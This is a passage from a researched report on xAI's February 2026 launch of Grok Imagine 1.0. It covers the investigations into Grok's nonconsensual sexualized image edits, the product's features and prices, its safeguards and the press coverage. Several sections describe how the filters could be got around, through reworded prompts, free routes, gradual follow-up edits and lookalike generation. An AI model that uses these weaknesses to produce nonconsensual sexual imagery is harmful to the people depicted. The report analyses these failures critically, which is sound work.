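- tampering with a data processing system
- running an illegal online platform

The prosecutor's statement and the history of the case only partly support the many headlines that presented the search as a response to Grok's images. The CSAM suspicions date from November, before the surge of edited photos, and at least three of the other offenses under investigation don't depend on Grok's ability to make images.

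Prosecutors also asked Musk and Linda Yaccarino, X's former chief executive, to attend voluntary interviews on April 20, and summoned X employees as witnesses for the same week. The office called its approach "constructive" and said it aimed to get X to comply with French law. X called the search part of a "politicized criminal investigation" and denied wrongdoing, DW reported. The prosecutor's office announced the same day that it was leaving X.

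The statement refers to how Grok works "on the X platform" and does not name xAI as a suspect, but in May the Paris prosecutor's office (2026) asked investigating judges to bring xAI into the case. The office then described the deepfake offense as the online distribution of sexual content that reproduces a person's image or words without consent. Under that definition, making a picture in the Grok app without distributing it online would not be enough.

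### What the inquiries covered

No official statement from this period connects an investigation to Grok Imagine 1.0. The January statements came before the launch. The three from the Paris prosecutor, Ofcom and the ICO on February 3 came within about a day of the launch but do not mention the product. The closest link is in California's January 16 press release, in which Bonta's office criticized xAI for using spicy mode, then five months old, as a selling point.

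The launch is therefore unlikely to have caused any of these steps. French investigators had been working for months, and a search with Europol officers and summonses for named executives take preparation. The ICO and Ofcom had been in contact with the companies since the first week of January. Whether an inquiry could still apply to the new product depended on which companies and kinds of output it covered.

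| Inquiry | Grok on X | Standalone Grok | Video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris prosecutor | Yes | Not mentioned | Not mentioned, but a deepfake can be a video |
| Ofcom | Yes | No, apart from a possible case on age checks | Yes, if users share it on X |
| California | Yes | Yes, because the target is xAI | Not mentioned |
| Canada | Yes | Yes | Not mentioned at the opening, but the later findings treat video as a form of synthetic media |
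| European Commission | Yes | No | Not mentioned |
| ICO | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Only the ICO's announcement, made a day after the launch, expressly mentions video as something Grok might produce. The others mostly refer to "images", consistent with a scandal that had been about still pictures in public threads. None of the announcements mentions the API.

Most of the laws are broad enough to cover a video. The scope of the investigations is the bigger obstacle. Ofcom's and the Commission's, two of the investigations with the heaviest possible fines, concerned X as a platform, so neither would have covered a video that someone made on grok.com and sent to friends through another messaging service.

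### Demands and letters

Other governments put pressure on the companies without opening a formal investigation. Japan's Cabinet Office summoned representatives of X's Japanese subsidiary on January 9, asked for improvements and handed over written questions. A week later the minister responsible, Kimi Onoda, said that X had not replied. She raised the possibility of "administrative guidance" under Japan's AI Promotion Act, but this guidance is not binding and the act has no explicit penalties. In India, the member of parliament Priyanka Chaturvedi asked the IT ministry to review Grok's safety mechanisms, and the government demanded that X deal with the images.

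In the United States, a group of 35 attorneys general wrote to xAI on January 23. They acknowledged that its recent measures seemed to have reduced the volume of images but wanted assurances that the safeguards were "effective, durable, and consistently enforced", according to the Wisconsin Department of Justice (2026). They asked xAI how it would make Grok incapable of producing nonconsensual intimate images or CSAM and how it would eliminate existing material. They also urged it to honor removal requests, which the federal Take It Down Act would not require until May.

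The same group judged xAI's intentions more harshly than most of the regulators did. According to the D.C. Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Schwalb Demands That X Stop Flood of Nonconsensual, Sexually Explicit*, xAI "purposely designed" Grok to be able to produce explicit material before building it into X. A letter of this kind can precede a lawsuit but does not itself oblige a company to act.

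On January 14, Irish police announced that they had 200 investigations under way into child sexual abuse images made with Grok, and their cybercrime bureau confirmed an inquiry into Grok itself.

### Three national blocks

Three Southeast Asian governments acted faster than any of the regulators and cut off access to Grok. Indonesia was first, on January 10. Its communications minister, Meutya Hafid, called nonconsensual sexual deepfakes a serious violation of human rights and dignity. Malaysia's communications regulator suspended access the next day. The Philippines followed on January 16, citing its laws against child pornography and cybercrime.

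| Country | Blocked | Restored | What came before the block ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indonesia | January 10 | February 1 | Assurances from the company |
| Malaysia | January 11 | January 23 | X announced additional safety measures |
| Philippines | January 16 | January 21 | xAI committed to removing certain tools |

The blocks lasted 22, 12 and 5 days. They gave the companies a more immediate reason to negotiate than an investigation that might take a year. But all three governments restored access based on what the companies told them, while the European Commission, which had received similar promises, had decided to investigate further. xAI launched Grok Imagine 1.0 on February 2, one day after Grok became available again in Indonesia.

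## What xAI released on February 2, 2026

xAI announced Grok Imagine 1.0 in a series of posts on X, calling it "our biggest leap yet". Clips could now last 10 seconds and have a resolution of 720p (1,280 by 720 pixels, the lower of the two common high-definition formats), with "dramatically better audio". Musk shared the announcement and added that version 1.0 was "now in wide release", Storyboard18 reported.

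The software made clips from a written description or a still picture, with matching speech, sound effects or music. xAI also claimed that the new version was much better at following instructions, including follow-up prompts to change part of a result. The Tech Outlook's *xAI officially introduces Grok Imagine 1.0* listed animating one's own photos and making memes among the uses.

TechSpot noticed poor lip syncing in the clips xAI had chosen to demonstrate its new audio. Oliver Campbell of the game company Capcom put a cartoon character into a fast, realistic scene and found that the picture "gets very messy at 10 seconds". Some users got around the time limit by joining clips. Dogan Ural, xAI's "creative ambassador", made a 50-second film in which the same android wakes up, flies over a landscape and plays the cello.

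### The app and the API

xAI had opened its video tools to outside developers five days earlier, on January 28. Coverage often treats the two releases as one product, but they had different users, limits and prices.

| | Consumer release, February 2 | API, January 28 |
|---|---|---|
| Who could use it | People using Grok on X, grok.com or the Grok mobile app | Developers, and customers of companies that built it into their products |
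| Longest new clip | 10 seconds | 15 seconds |
| Resolution | Up to 720p | 480p or 720p |
| Starting material | Text or a still picture | Text, a still picture or an existing video |
| Price | No charge per clip, but length depended on the user's plan | $4.20 per minute of video |

*xAI's Cost-Effective Video Generator*, an article in DeepLearning.AI's newsletter The Batch, lists the consumer version as free on X's Basic and Premium plans, with longer videos on Premium. According to the technology site KOCPC, free users could make clips of up to six seconds, so the advertised 10-second length seems to have been for paying customers.

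With the API, a developer's program submits a request, receives an ID number and uses it to collect the finished clip. TestingCatalog reported that the companies Fal, ComfyUI, InVideo, Flora and HeyGen were adding the service to their own creative tools. Their customers could use xAI's model without opening Grok or X.

The Batch lists editing existing video as a feature of Grok Imagine 1.0. The launch posts that TechSpot reproduced do not mention it, while xAI's *Grok Imagine API* (2026) describes it in detail. Developers could certainly edit video this way in early February, but it is less clear that ordinary users could.

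Grok Imagine cost developers $4.20 a minute, or 70 cents for a 10-second clip. The Batch gives the same price for a rival, Kling 2.5 Turbo, but without sound. Google's Veo 3.1 Preview cost $12 a minute, and OpenAI's Sora 2 Pro cost $30, about seven times as much as Grok Imagine.

### Rankings and speed

Grok Imagine started in first place in Artificial Analysis's rankings for both video made from text and video made from a still picture, ahead of Runway Gen-4.5, Kling 2.5 Turbo and Veo 3.1. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, has viewers choose between two clips without knowing which model made each one. The Batch disclosed that Andrew Ng, who founded DeepLearning.AI, has personally invested in Artificial Analysis.

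The text-to-video ranking that xAI advertised dates from January 28, before the consumer release, so it applies to the model offered to developers. The app may have used the same model, but xAI published no technical details to confirm this.

LMArena, which also ranks models by people's votes, placed Grok Imagine first for animating still pictures but fourth for making video from text. It scores models with the Elo rating system from chess. If one model is rated *d* points above another, viewers should prefer it in a fraction 1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400)) of comparisons.

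| LMArena ranking | Grok Imagine | Rivals named by The Batch | Comparisons Grok Imagine should win |
|---|---|---|---|
| Still picture to video | 1,400 (first) | Veo 3.1: 1,395 | 50.7% against Veo 3.1 |
| Text to video | 1,362 (fourth) | Veo 3.1: 1,371; Sora 2 Pro: 1,369 | 48.7% against Veo 3.1 |

Only a few points separated first place from fourth in both categories, so Grok Imagine's exact rank means little. It was among the best video generators available.

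For editing, xAI relied on its own test. Raters compared pairs of edited videos based on IVEBench, a collection of source clips with written instructions for changing them. They preferred Grok Imagine's version 64.1 percent of the time against Runway Aleph and 57 percent against Kling O1. When they judged only how well the models had followed the instructions, those figures fell to 57.4 and 53.1 percent. xAI did not give the number of raters or comparisons. If there were only a few hundred comparisons, chance could explain the 53.1 percent.

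xAI also advertised "the world's fastest" video API, a claim that the independent measurements do not support. Artificial Analysis found that Grok Imagine took 110.1 seconds on average to make a video. Kling 2.5 Turbo took 89.2 seconds and Vidu Q2 only 39.1, while MiniMax Hailuo 2.3 took 167.1 and Sora 2 Pro 448.4. The Batch did not give the length of the videos, so some models may have had more work to do than others.

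In its own speed test, xAI ran 10 prompts 10 times on each model and reported the median time to generate an eight-second clip at 720p. It used its own API for Grok Imagine but reached most competitors through Fal, which could have added to their times.

None of these tests measured which requests the model would refuse. The Batch noted that xAI also disclosed nothing about how it had built the model, although in 2024 it had at least said what kind of network Aurora was. So outsiders could not tell whether xAI had kept sexual material or pictures of children out of the training data.

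### Later versions

Bloomberg's *Musk’s xAI ‘Doubling Down’ on AI Videos After OpenAI Nixes Sora* (2026) reports that in March, after OpenAI decided to discontinue Sora, Musk promised that the next Grok Imagine release would be "epic" and wrote "We are doubling down". Grok Imagine Video 1.5 soon succeeded the February model. It first appeared as a preview in the API, where it animated still pictures, The Decoder reported.

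xAI announced the full release on June 17, along with a faster version, as The Tech Outlook's *xAI introduces its new image-to-video model, Grok Imagine Video 1.5* reported. The faster version made a six-second clip in about 25 seconds, but the resolution was still limited to 720p, according to WinBuzzer's *xAI Releases Grok Imagine Video 1.5 for AI Video Creators* (2026). A new model for still pictures, Imagine Image 2.0, followed in August (DoNews' *SpaceXAI发布Imagine Image 2.0模型，上线Grok平台* (2026)).

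In November, SpaceX's AI group laid off around 60 people, most of the Grok Imagine team, according to The Information's *Elon Musk’s AI Group Guts Grok Video Generation Team*. *SpaceX AI据悉在Grok Imagine视频团队裁员60人* (2026), from the Chinese outlet 界面, reported that the tool remained open to users, with a few employees left to run it.

### The SpaceX acquisition

On the day of the launch, Musk also announced on SpaceX's website that the company was acquiring xAI. The deal valued SpaceX at $1 trillion and xAI at $250 billion, according to people familiar with it cited in Bloomberg's *Musk’s SpaceX Combines With xAI at $1.25 Trillion Valuation* (2026). SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed with the US securities regulator in June, gives February 2 as the date the acquisition took effect, though TechSpot's wording that SpaceX "is acquiring" xAI could suggest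 that the deal was still pending.

xAI needed the money. Bloomberg's *Musk’s SpaceX Merger Provides Lifeline for Debt-Ridden xAI* (2026) described its parent company, which also owned X, as having billions of dollars in debt, strong competitors, little revenue compared with SpaceX and growing regulatory trouble over the sexualized images. SpaceX's filing shows that its AI segment had an operating loss of about $6.4 billion in 2025 on revenue of $3.2 billion. SpaceX was also preparing to sell shares to the public, as Gerut (2026), in *Elon Musk’s SpaceX buys xAI in stunning deal valued at $1.25 trillion*, noted.

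There is no direct evidence that xAI timed the release to coincide with the deal, though a popular new product would have helped a company in its position. The API launch five days earlier suggests that the rollout was already under way.

### The count of 1.245 billion videos

xAI's announcement also stated that Imagine had "generated 1.245 billion videos in the last 30 days alone", a number that Social Media Today (2026) questioned the same day. It works out to 41.5 million videos a day, or about 480 every second. The 30 days began around January 3, while users were still flooding X with sexualized edits of people's photos, and continued through the weeks in which most of the investigations opened. The older versions of Grok Imagine made these videos, so the figure does not measure demand for version 1.0.

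At the height of the abuse in January, @Grok posted roughly 490,000 images a day. Grok Imagine generated about 85 times as many videos a day on average.

SpaceX's filing allows a rough check of xAI's video total. It lists 89 million accounts using Grok's AI features each month at the end of 2025, and 117 million at the end of March 2026. The total would be 11 to 14 videos per account. Many people presumably used Grok only for text, so those who made videos must have averaged more, which is plausible because people often make several attempts before they get a clip they like. SpaceX warns in the filing that its account totals may include bots, and xAI did not say whether its video count included automated requests.

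xAI gave no breakdown of the total. It did not disclose how many clips were sexual, how many showed real people, how many began with an uploaded photo or how many requests its filters had blocked. Even a very low rate of abuse would matter at this scale. If one video in a thousand had sexualized a real person without consent, there would have been about 1.2 million such videos in a month. No one outside the company has the data to show whether the actual rate was higher or lower.

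Output seems to have kept growing. *Making Life Multiplanetary*, an unofficial summary of SpaceX's share prospectus, gives monthly totals of more than 2 billion videos and about 10 billion images.

### Functions that could be misused

Animating a photo is the function most closely connected to the January abuse. According to xAI's API documentation, *Video Overview*, the uploaded picture "becomes the starting point" for the video, so a clip made from a photo of a real woman begins with her face and surroundings. The user's written instructions then determine what she appears to do, and version 1.0's better speech could also make her appear to talk. A user could also try to animate a picture that had already been altered, such as one of the bikini edits from X.

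The API let users edit existing video instead of generating a whole scene. The documentation describes "targeted changes to people, objects, style, or motion" that leave the rest of the footage as it was. In its example, the user supplies a video of a woman and asks for a silver necklace to be added. Changing her clothes is technically similar, and whether the software would do it depends on the safeguards. A fake based on real footage may also be more convincing, because the background and much of the movement are real. Another API feature let users animate a character with their own recorded performance.

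Follow-up prompts let a user reach a result gradually, as the strangers who edited Maddie's photo on X had done. A filter that checks each request separately can miss this because each change may look small.

By May 2026 the documentation also described two functions that may not have existed at launch. One used reference photos to put a person into a new scene. The other continued a video from its last frame, so a user could extend a scene past the limit on clip length.

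Competing products could also animate photos, and all these functions have ordinary uses in advertising and film. An important difference, according to The Batch, was that Grok Imagine was built into X. xAI's developer documentation describes videos as "subject to content policy review" but doesn't explain what the review would block.

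## The safeguards in place at release

xAI launched Grok Imagine 1.0 under restrictions that it and X had introduced during January, and announced no new ones with the product. Most of them were responses to still pictures that the @Grok account had posted on X. The companies disclosed much less about how the restrictions applied to the standalone app or the API, and X worded its main announcement for images, not video.

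### The first response

X Corp. told the Privacy Commissioner of Canada that it activated its crisis protocol on December 28, when it and xAI began "sweeps" for sexualized images and the requests behind them. On January 2, however, Ars Technica's *xAI silent after Grok sexualized images of kids* (2026) reported that xAI, X's safety team and Musk had not acknowledged the problem on their feeds. @Grok had posted an apology for a picture of two young girls, but only because a user had asked the chatbot to write one.

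In its first official statement, on January 3, X's safety team said that X removes illegal content, permanently suspends accounts and works with law enforcement where necessary. It added that anyone who prompts Grok to make illegal content "will suffer the same consequences as if they upload ...". The team announced no change to Grok itself, as Ars Technica's *X blames users for Grok-generated CSAM; no fixes announced* (2026) pointed out.

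The companies later said that they had strengthened safeguards against sexualized images of minors "on or around 4 January". Their lawyers gave that date in a letter to Offlimits, a Dutch foundation that was suing them, and Amsterdam District Court's *Interim Judgement* (2026) quotes the letter. According to the letter, the safeguards included input filters, which check a request before the model makes anything.

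xAI also filtered finished outputs. The example it gave the Canadian commissioner was a classifier that looks for key words such as "child". That can stop a request that states the person's age, but if a user writes "put her in a bikini" under a photo of a 12-year-old, the software has to judge age from the picture.

### The subscription limit

On January 8, according to the commissioner's findings, xAI stopped @Grok from making images for anyone without an active X Premium subscription. News outlets reported this the next morning, relying mostly on the chatbot's replies to users that image generation and editing were "currently limited to paying subscribers".

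The replies overstated the change. Belanger (2026), in *X’s half-assed attempt to paywall Grok doesn’t block free image editing*, criticized reporters for treating the chatbot as a company spokesperson. TechSpot reported that the limit stopped free users only when they replied publicly to @Grok. They could still edit pictures on X's desktop site, or by pressing and holding an image in the mobile app. The standalone app had not changed. On January 15, the day after X announced further restrictions, The Washington Times (2026) found that free users could still open a picture on X, select the edit button and type a request.

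The argument for a paywall is that the company can more easily identify subscribers who break the law, because they have a credit card on file. Henry Ajder, a deepfake researcher, doubted this, because people can give false details or use temporary payment methods. He also objected that identifying users helps only after someone has made the image, according to Nolan (2026), in *Lawmakers and victims criticize the choice to limit Grok’s AI image generation*. Ashley St. Clair, a writer who has a child with Musk and was a target, said many of the accounts targeting her already belonged to verified users. The British prime minister's spokesperson said the change merely turned the creation of unlawful images "into a premium service".

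The limit's one clear benefit was to reduce the number of people who could post an altered photo under the original with a single reply, because the limit applied to the only route that published its results automatically. People could still use the free routes to make such an image privately or to post it by hand.

### The January 14 announcement

Six days later, X's safety team announced two more restrictions. First, it said that technical measures now kept @Grok from altering photos to show real people in bikinis or other skimpy clothes, even for paying subscribers, as Bloomberg Law's *XAI Blocks Grok From Making Sexualized Images of Real People* (2026) reported.

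The second restriction concerned generating new pictures of real people in bikinis, underwear or similar clothing. X said it would block this through the @Grok account and the chat window on X, but only "in those jurisdictions where it's illegal", according to DW. Under the announcement, a user in a country without such a law could no longer have @Grok edit an actress's photo to put her in a bikini, but could still request a new picture of her in one by giving only her name. DeepLearning.AI's *Undressed Images Spur Regulators* also described edits as blocked worldwide and generation as blocked only where it was illegal.

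Blocking by country can protect the person pictured only from users in countries where the block applies. TechSpot said Britain was one of them, but a woman there was still unprotected from a stranger in a country without a block. The block also requires someone to decide what each country prohibits, and according to the same DeepLearning.AI article, the legal status of "undressed" pictures that stop short of nudity was not yet settled.

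The companies have given different dates for when these protections began. They told the Canadian commissioner that xAI had blocked @Grok from answering undressing requests on January 8, the same day as the subscription limit, and extended the block to Grok on X and Standalone Grok on January 14. The letter to Offlimits gives the date for worldwide safeguards on pictures of real people in revealing clothing as "as of at least 20 January", which allows for an earlier start. AI Forensics' measurements provide some outside support for the earlier date, since the sharp drop in revealing images had already happened by January 13 and 14, before or just as X made its announcement.

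The letter also describes a broader restriction than the one X had announced on January 14. It says xAI had restricted the generation of such pictures "globally", with no exception for countries where they are legal. If that is accurate, the blocking by country had become largely redundant by the time Grok Imagine 1.0 came out.

### What the measures covered on February 2

The table combines the public announcements with what the companies later told the commissioner and the Dutch court. "Covered" means that a company said, or wrote in its terms, that the measure applied. The table does not show whether the measures worked, and journalists began finding ways around them within days.

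| Measure | @Grok account | X's edit button | Standalone Grok | API |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger filters on sexualized images of minors (January 4) | Covered | Covered | Covered on grok.com; not disclosed for the app | Not disclosed |
| Paid subscription required (January 8–9) | Covered | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| No edits of real people into revealing clothing (January 8–20) | Covered | Covered | Covered | Not disclosed |
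| Blocking by country (January 14) | Covered | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |
| xAI's acceptable use policy | Covered | Covered | Covered | Covered |

The edit button gets most of its entries from Standalone Grok, which carried out the edits. The companies did not list the button separately.

The entries for the standalone app are less certain than those for the website. xAI told the commissioner that it had extended the block on undressing requests to Standalone Grok, which includes both the app and the website. But the letter to Offlimits lists only the @Grok account, the chat window on X and the chatbot at grok.com. The Amsterdam District Court said it was unclear why the January measures apparently left out the app. The lawyers may have written an incomplete list, but their clients had good reason to mention the app if it was protected, because phone users were a large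 part of Grok Imagine's audience.

Most of what the table records about Standalone Grok became public only in March and June. At launch, someone relying on X's January 14 announcement would have known about new restrictions on X but nothing definite about the standalone app, where many people would try the new video model.

### Whether free users had access

Reports from the time disagree on who could use Grok Imagine in February. Social Media Today wrote on launch day that the tool could produce impressive videos for anyone who was "a paying X user", while another site listed six-second clips as available to free users. eWeek's *xAI Launches Grok Imagine 1.0 Video Generator Amid Ongoing Safety Controversies* said only that xAI had put "some features" behind a paywall.

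In February, free users could not get images from @Grok on X, but later complaints show that they could still make pictures and short videos in Standalone Grok. Around March 20, users noticed that free access to Grok Imagine had disappeared. One wrote that "the free 6-sec videos" had been the best part, and another that free limits had still existed one or two days earlier, according to CTech's *New Grok Imagine limits spark user fury*. Offlimits had also reported making illegal images with a free Grok account on March 9.

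Cyprus Mail's *Dutch court rules against Grok over AI generated undressing images* (2026) reported that, at a court hearing in March, xAI's lawyers listed the restriction of image generation to paid subscribers among the safeguards for real people. According to the judgment, that restriction applied to the @Grok account. It did not close the free route, which remained open on the day of the launch and for more than six weeks afterward.

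xAI later ended free generation in the app's Imagine tab, possibly because of rising demand, safety concerns or both. LatestLY's *xAI Restricts Grok Imagine Image and Video Generation to SuperGrok Subscribers* attributed the change to demand and reported that an xAI employee had confirmed it, describing it as paid-only "in the near term". But xAI listed the change among its new safeguards in its response to the Canadian commissioner.

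### The written rules

xAI's (2025) acceptable use policy took effect on January 2, 2025, and applies to consumers, developers and businesses. It forbids "the sexualization or exploitation of children", pornographic depictions of a person's likeness, and violations of privacy or of the right to control commercial use of one's identity. Users may not circumvent safeguards unless they are on an official testing team or have xAI's "official blessing". xAI can penalize violations with measures up to account termination, and says it reports suspected CSAM to the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children.

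The policy did not expressly forbid undressing someone in a photo. A picture of a real woman in a string bikini arguably violates her privacy but is not obviously pornographic. xAI's technical restrictions had become stricter than its written rules on this point, since the software was supposed to refuse bikini edits that the policy did not clearly prohibit.

The current policy, dated August 14, 2026, closes that gap by banning "undressing or nudifying real persons" and otherwise altering someone's likeness to show them in a sexual context (SpaceXSI, 2026). ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes to companies' terms, first captured the clause on July 12 (*Prohibition on Nudifying Real Persons*, 2026). The clause could be somewhat older, since the service records when it finds a text, not when the company wrote it. But it was probably not in force at the launch. When xAI defended its rules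 to the Canadian commissioner in the first half of 2026, it cited the bans on pornographic likenesses and on sexualizing children, although a ban on undressing people would have been the obvious one to cite.

In 2024, X formally allowed users to post adult content as long as the people involved had consented, according to *Elon Musk turned Twitter into X—now he's turning X into XXX* (Confino, 2024). The rule also covers AI-generated material, the Milwaukee Independent reported. X forbids CSAM and nonconsensual nudity, and its January 14 statement declared "zero tolerance" for both and for "unwanted sexual content" (SiliconANGLE, 2026). Of these three categories, only "unwanted sexual content" clearly covers images altered to show an adult in underwear. X told the commissioner that it gave its safety staff stricter guidelines on such content on January 16 and 22, but did not say what they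 were.

Consent is hard to enforce under any of these rules because, as both companies told the commissioner, they had no process for checking whether the person in a picture had agreed to it.

### Musk's standard for nudity

Musk did not want to eliminate sexual content from Grok. In January he said the US version was supposed to allow "upper body nudity of imaginary adult humans" but nothing beyond that, according to Dodds in *Inside Grok's pivot to porn*. IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* reported that he compared this to what viewers can see in R-rated films. He said Grok would follow local law elsewhere, and *California Launches Investigation Into Grok's Nonconsensual Sexual Images* quotes him as saying that Grok's "operating principle" is to obey the laws of any country or state.

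The standard is coherent, and a film studio can follow it easily because it knows who its actors are and how old they are. An image generator has to infer both from a request and a picture. The consumer groups' test in August 2025 had already shown how difficult this is. Users could get around the block on uploaded photos by generating a lookalike, whom the software may treat as imaginary.

Rivals avoided part of this problem by not offering sexual material. IBTimes UK contrasts xAI with Google and OpenAI, which kept their video generators, Veo and Sora, away from explicit content. A company that tries to block all nudity doesn't need to decide whether a nude person is real, although it still has to recognize a bikini edit. This difference in policy does not prove that the rivals' filters were reliable. *Undressed Images Spur Regulators* warned that people could also make nonconsensual sexualized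 images with Google's and OpenAI's image generators or, with more effort, Photoshop.

### Content review in the API

xAI announced its video API on January 28, two weeks after X had promised to stop the undressing of real people, without a word about safety. The announcement covers quality, price and speed, invites "parents" among others to use the tool, and quotes five partner companies. One of them, InVideo, praised the model for visuals that are "creatively restrictive to make using other models". The phrase could refer to looser filters, or just to greater technical ability. The entry for that day in SpaceXSI's *Release Notes* (2026) is a single sentence on the availability of video and improved image generation.

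Developers who use the API today can see that some moderation takes place. When a video is finished, the system returns its address, its length and a field called "respect_moderation", which is either true or false. The sample code in xAI's *Video Generation* displays the video if the value is true and otherwise prints "Video filtered by moderation". The system can also reject a job outright, but it uses the same error code for blocked content and for ordinary mistakes such as an unsupported clip length, so a developer can't tell from the code alone whether a customer asked for something forbidden.

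That page describes the API as it was in late 2026, and it is harder to establish what existed in February.

| Document | Date | What it shows about moderation |
|---|---|---|
| xAI's API announcement | January 28, 2026 | Nothing |
| Glama's copy of early instructions | Undated, describes the first video model | A finished video comes with only an address and a length |
| Apidog's guide | Undated, uses the first video model | "respect_moderation" appears in the response |
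| xAI's overview of its video tools | Updated May 6, 2026 | Videos are "subject to content policy review" |
| xAI's video generation page | Late 2026 | The field, the filter message and the error code |

Glama's *Video Generation and Edit* and Apidog's *How to use the Grok text to video API (complete guide)* together suggest that the field appeared while the February model was still in use, perhaps some weeks after its release. Both are third-party sources, and either could have omitted or misreported details. xAI could have had filters before the field existed, because a service can reject requests without documenting how. xAI mentions the review in one line of a list of limitations, next to the maximum resolution. None of these documents specifies which content the review blocks or whether January's restrictions on pictures of real people applied to developers.

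The API also made it harder to find the person responsible for an abusive request. xAI could see which developer had sent it, but that developer might have thousands of customers. In September 2026 the company introduced an identifier that lets it attribute a violation to an individual customer instead of the developer's key. The release notes list this identifier, and the custom content guidelines that followed in October, for text requests but not for video.

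### Who should answer for misuse

xAI and X argued that the responsibility for illegal images lies mainly with the people who request them. "Grok does not spontaneously generate" images, Musk wrote, as B2B News (2026) quoted him. Someone has to choose a victim, type the request and often reword it until it gets past a filter, breaking rules that they accepted when they signed up. The companies' lawyers told the Amsterdam court that such a user "uses Grok as a tool", and that no developer can guarantee complete compliance. That last point is correct. If one successful trick were enough to make a company liable, nobody could offer an image editor at all.

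The companies said they started a crisis response on the day they learned of the problem, strengthened the filters for minors about a week later, restricted @Grok after 11 days and extended the main restriction to their other products after 17 days. X suspended offenders and reported some to the police. On January 14, Musk asked users, "Can anyone actually break Grok image moderation?" This invited the public to look for remaining flaws, although his company's policy forbade such attempts without permission.

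The commissioner judged the response too slow given the number of images, counting more than ten days between the start of the crisis protocol and the main technical measures. The Center for Countering Digital Hate estimated that Grok produced three million sexualized images over almost exactly the same period. xAI could have switched off image editing in public replies on the first day, without waiting for perfect filters. When it did restrict @Grok, it left the feature on for paying users.

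X's comparison between prompting and uploading is also weaker than it sounds, because xAI's own software makes the illegal picture when someone prompts Grok, whereas an uploader already has it. Riana Pfefferkorn of Stanford University told Nolan that this was the first time a platform had itself generated nonconsensual pornography at scale. Even if a user is guilty of a crime, the company may still have built a product that made the crime too easy.

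Penalties for users work only if someone notices the violation. On X, victims and researchers could see the pictures and report them. X told the commissioner that by March 6 it had removed 126 posts containing CSAM or nonconsensual intimate imagery after reports from Canadian users. When the commissioner asked for comparable figures on Standalone Grok, xAI said it had no reliable way to produce them.

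## How the press framed the timing

Two reports on the launch questioned its timing. Social Media Today (2026), a trade news site, opened with "Yeah, I don’t know about the timing of this one" and pointed to the investigations into Grok's sexualized images. Business Today, an Indian business magazine, wrote that the launch "comes at an odd time". Neither said what xAI should have waited for. Some other outlets covered the launch without mentioning the investigations.

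### The two articles

The Social Media Today piece is closer to an opinion column than a news report. After quoting xAI's figure of 1.245 billion videos in 30 days, it asks how many were "adult in nature" and how many showed people "who would have preferred not to be the stars". It then argues that X's safeguards aren't "particularly effective", because researchers could still get offensive images out of Grok, and adds that this "may also be by design".

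It gives three reasons for that suspicion. X's AI companions were built to talk about sex on request, Musk had reportedly encouraged "spicy" interactions to increase engagement, and X had reportedly gone ahead despite repeated warnings from its safety staff. The last two match The Washington Post's reporting from the day of the launch.

These reasons support part of the suspicion. xAI certainly designed Grok to produce sexual content, since it sold spicy mode as a feature, but that doesn't show that anyone wanted the protections for real people to fail. Ignoring warnings from safety staff is better evidence of recklessness than of intent, and the "may" in the sentence allows for both.

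Despite its doubts, the article says the tool "could be worth checking out", depending on readers' "tolerance for X's approach". It is also skeptical of AI video in general and predicts that users won't get Hollywood-quality films from the tool. It ends by noting that the new version is much better at animating still images, then adds, "And nudes, apparently".

Business Today covers the scandal in three sentences, one in the first paragraph and two in the last. The last paragraph calls the moment "a critical juncture for xAI" because of public and regulatory scrutiny. The rest is a product report that repeats xAI's claims about quality, speed and cost. The article names no regulator and describes no safeguard. Its word "odd" could mean that the launch was irresponsible or only that it was bad for publicity.

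Business Today had already covered much of the same upgrade 11 days earlier, on January 22. *Grok AI to now generate 10 second videos with better audio* (2026) quoted Musk as saying that Grok Imagine "now does 10 second videos with better video and much better audio". It reported that many X users were worried about the new feature because of the undressing scandal, but it did not call the timing odd.

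### How other outlets handled the scandal

eWeek put "Ongoing Safety Controversies" in its headline and gave about half of its article to them. It was also more specific than Business Today, covering the Paris search, the EU case and the new inquiry by Britain's data protection regulator. It wrote that a more powerful video tool "raises new questions about content moderation" but did not say what the questions were.

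*After Rampant AI-Powered Abuse, Grok Doubles Down With a New Video Generator* had the harshest framing, calling the January images "publicly shared, unfiltered, image-based sexual abuse". The phrase "doubles down" suggests that xAI was answering its critics with the launch. Musk used the same phrase in March, but about competing with OpenAI.

TechSpot mostly discussed users' clips and addressed the abuse only near the end, where it wrote that the update's effect on Grok's output "remains unclear". That was fair on launch day, when nobody had had time to test the new version thoroughly. The American Bazaar, an online news site, began with the new features and users' mixed reactions, then turned to the French and British investigations.

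*xAI's Cost-Effective Video Generator*, an article in DeepLearning.AI's newsletter The Batch, covers the scandal in one paragraph after the performance figures. The article was written well after the launch. It calls OpenAI's Sora 2 Pro "now-shuttered", and Bloomberg dates OpenAI's decision to discontinue Sora to the week of March 25, more than seven weeks after Grok Imagine 1.0 launched. The Batch had already covered the scandal in *Undressed Images Spur Regulators*, so the single paragraph is a poor measure of how seriously the newsletter took the subject.

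Two reports did not mention the investigations. Storyboard18 (2026) relayed xAI's and Musk's posts and called the number of videos a sign of "strong usage". Dogra (2026), in *6 New Features of Grok Imagine 1.0 [MUST TRY]* tried the product, asking for a tea vendor serving a robot and for two dragons talking in a storm. Neither request involved a real person or an uploaded photo, so the test could not have shown whether the safeguards worked. Dogra concluded that version 1.0 was "a step in the right direction".

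| Article | Scandal and investigations | Safeguards | What came from xAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social Media Today | Opening sentence and much of the text | Ineffective, perhaps by design | Launch posts, which it questions |
| Business Today | Three sentences | Under scrutiny; none described | Most of the article |
| eWeek | Headline and about half the text | January's paywall and "guardrails" | Launch posts and feature list |
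| TechSpot | Near the end | Added after the abuse, but reportedly bypassed | Launch posts and sample clips |
| The Batch | One paragraph | Abuse continued after xAI promised to act | Specifications and some test results |
| The American Bazaar | Second half | January's restrictions, with a gap in the standalone app | Launch post |
| Storyboard18 | None | None | Nearly everything |
| Dogra | None | None | Feature claims, followed by a short test |

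None of the eight articles in the table reports asking xAI or X about the timing or anything else. The views they attribute to the company come from its posts, its website and the @Grok account. The company might well have ignored a question. X and xAI did not respond when The New York Times (2026) asked for comment on its count of sexualized images, and xAI's press office sent Fortune (2026) an automated reply in January, "Legacy Media Lies". But a refusal to explain the date would have been worth reporting, particularly in an article that called the date odd.

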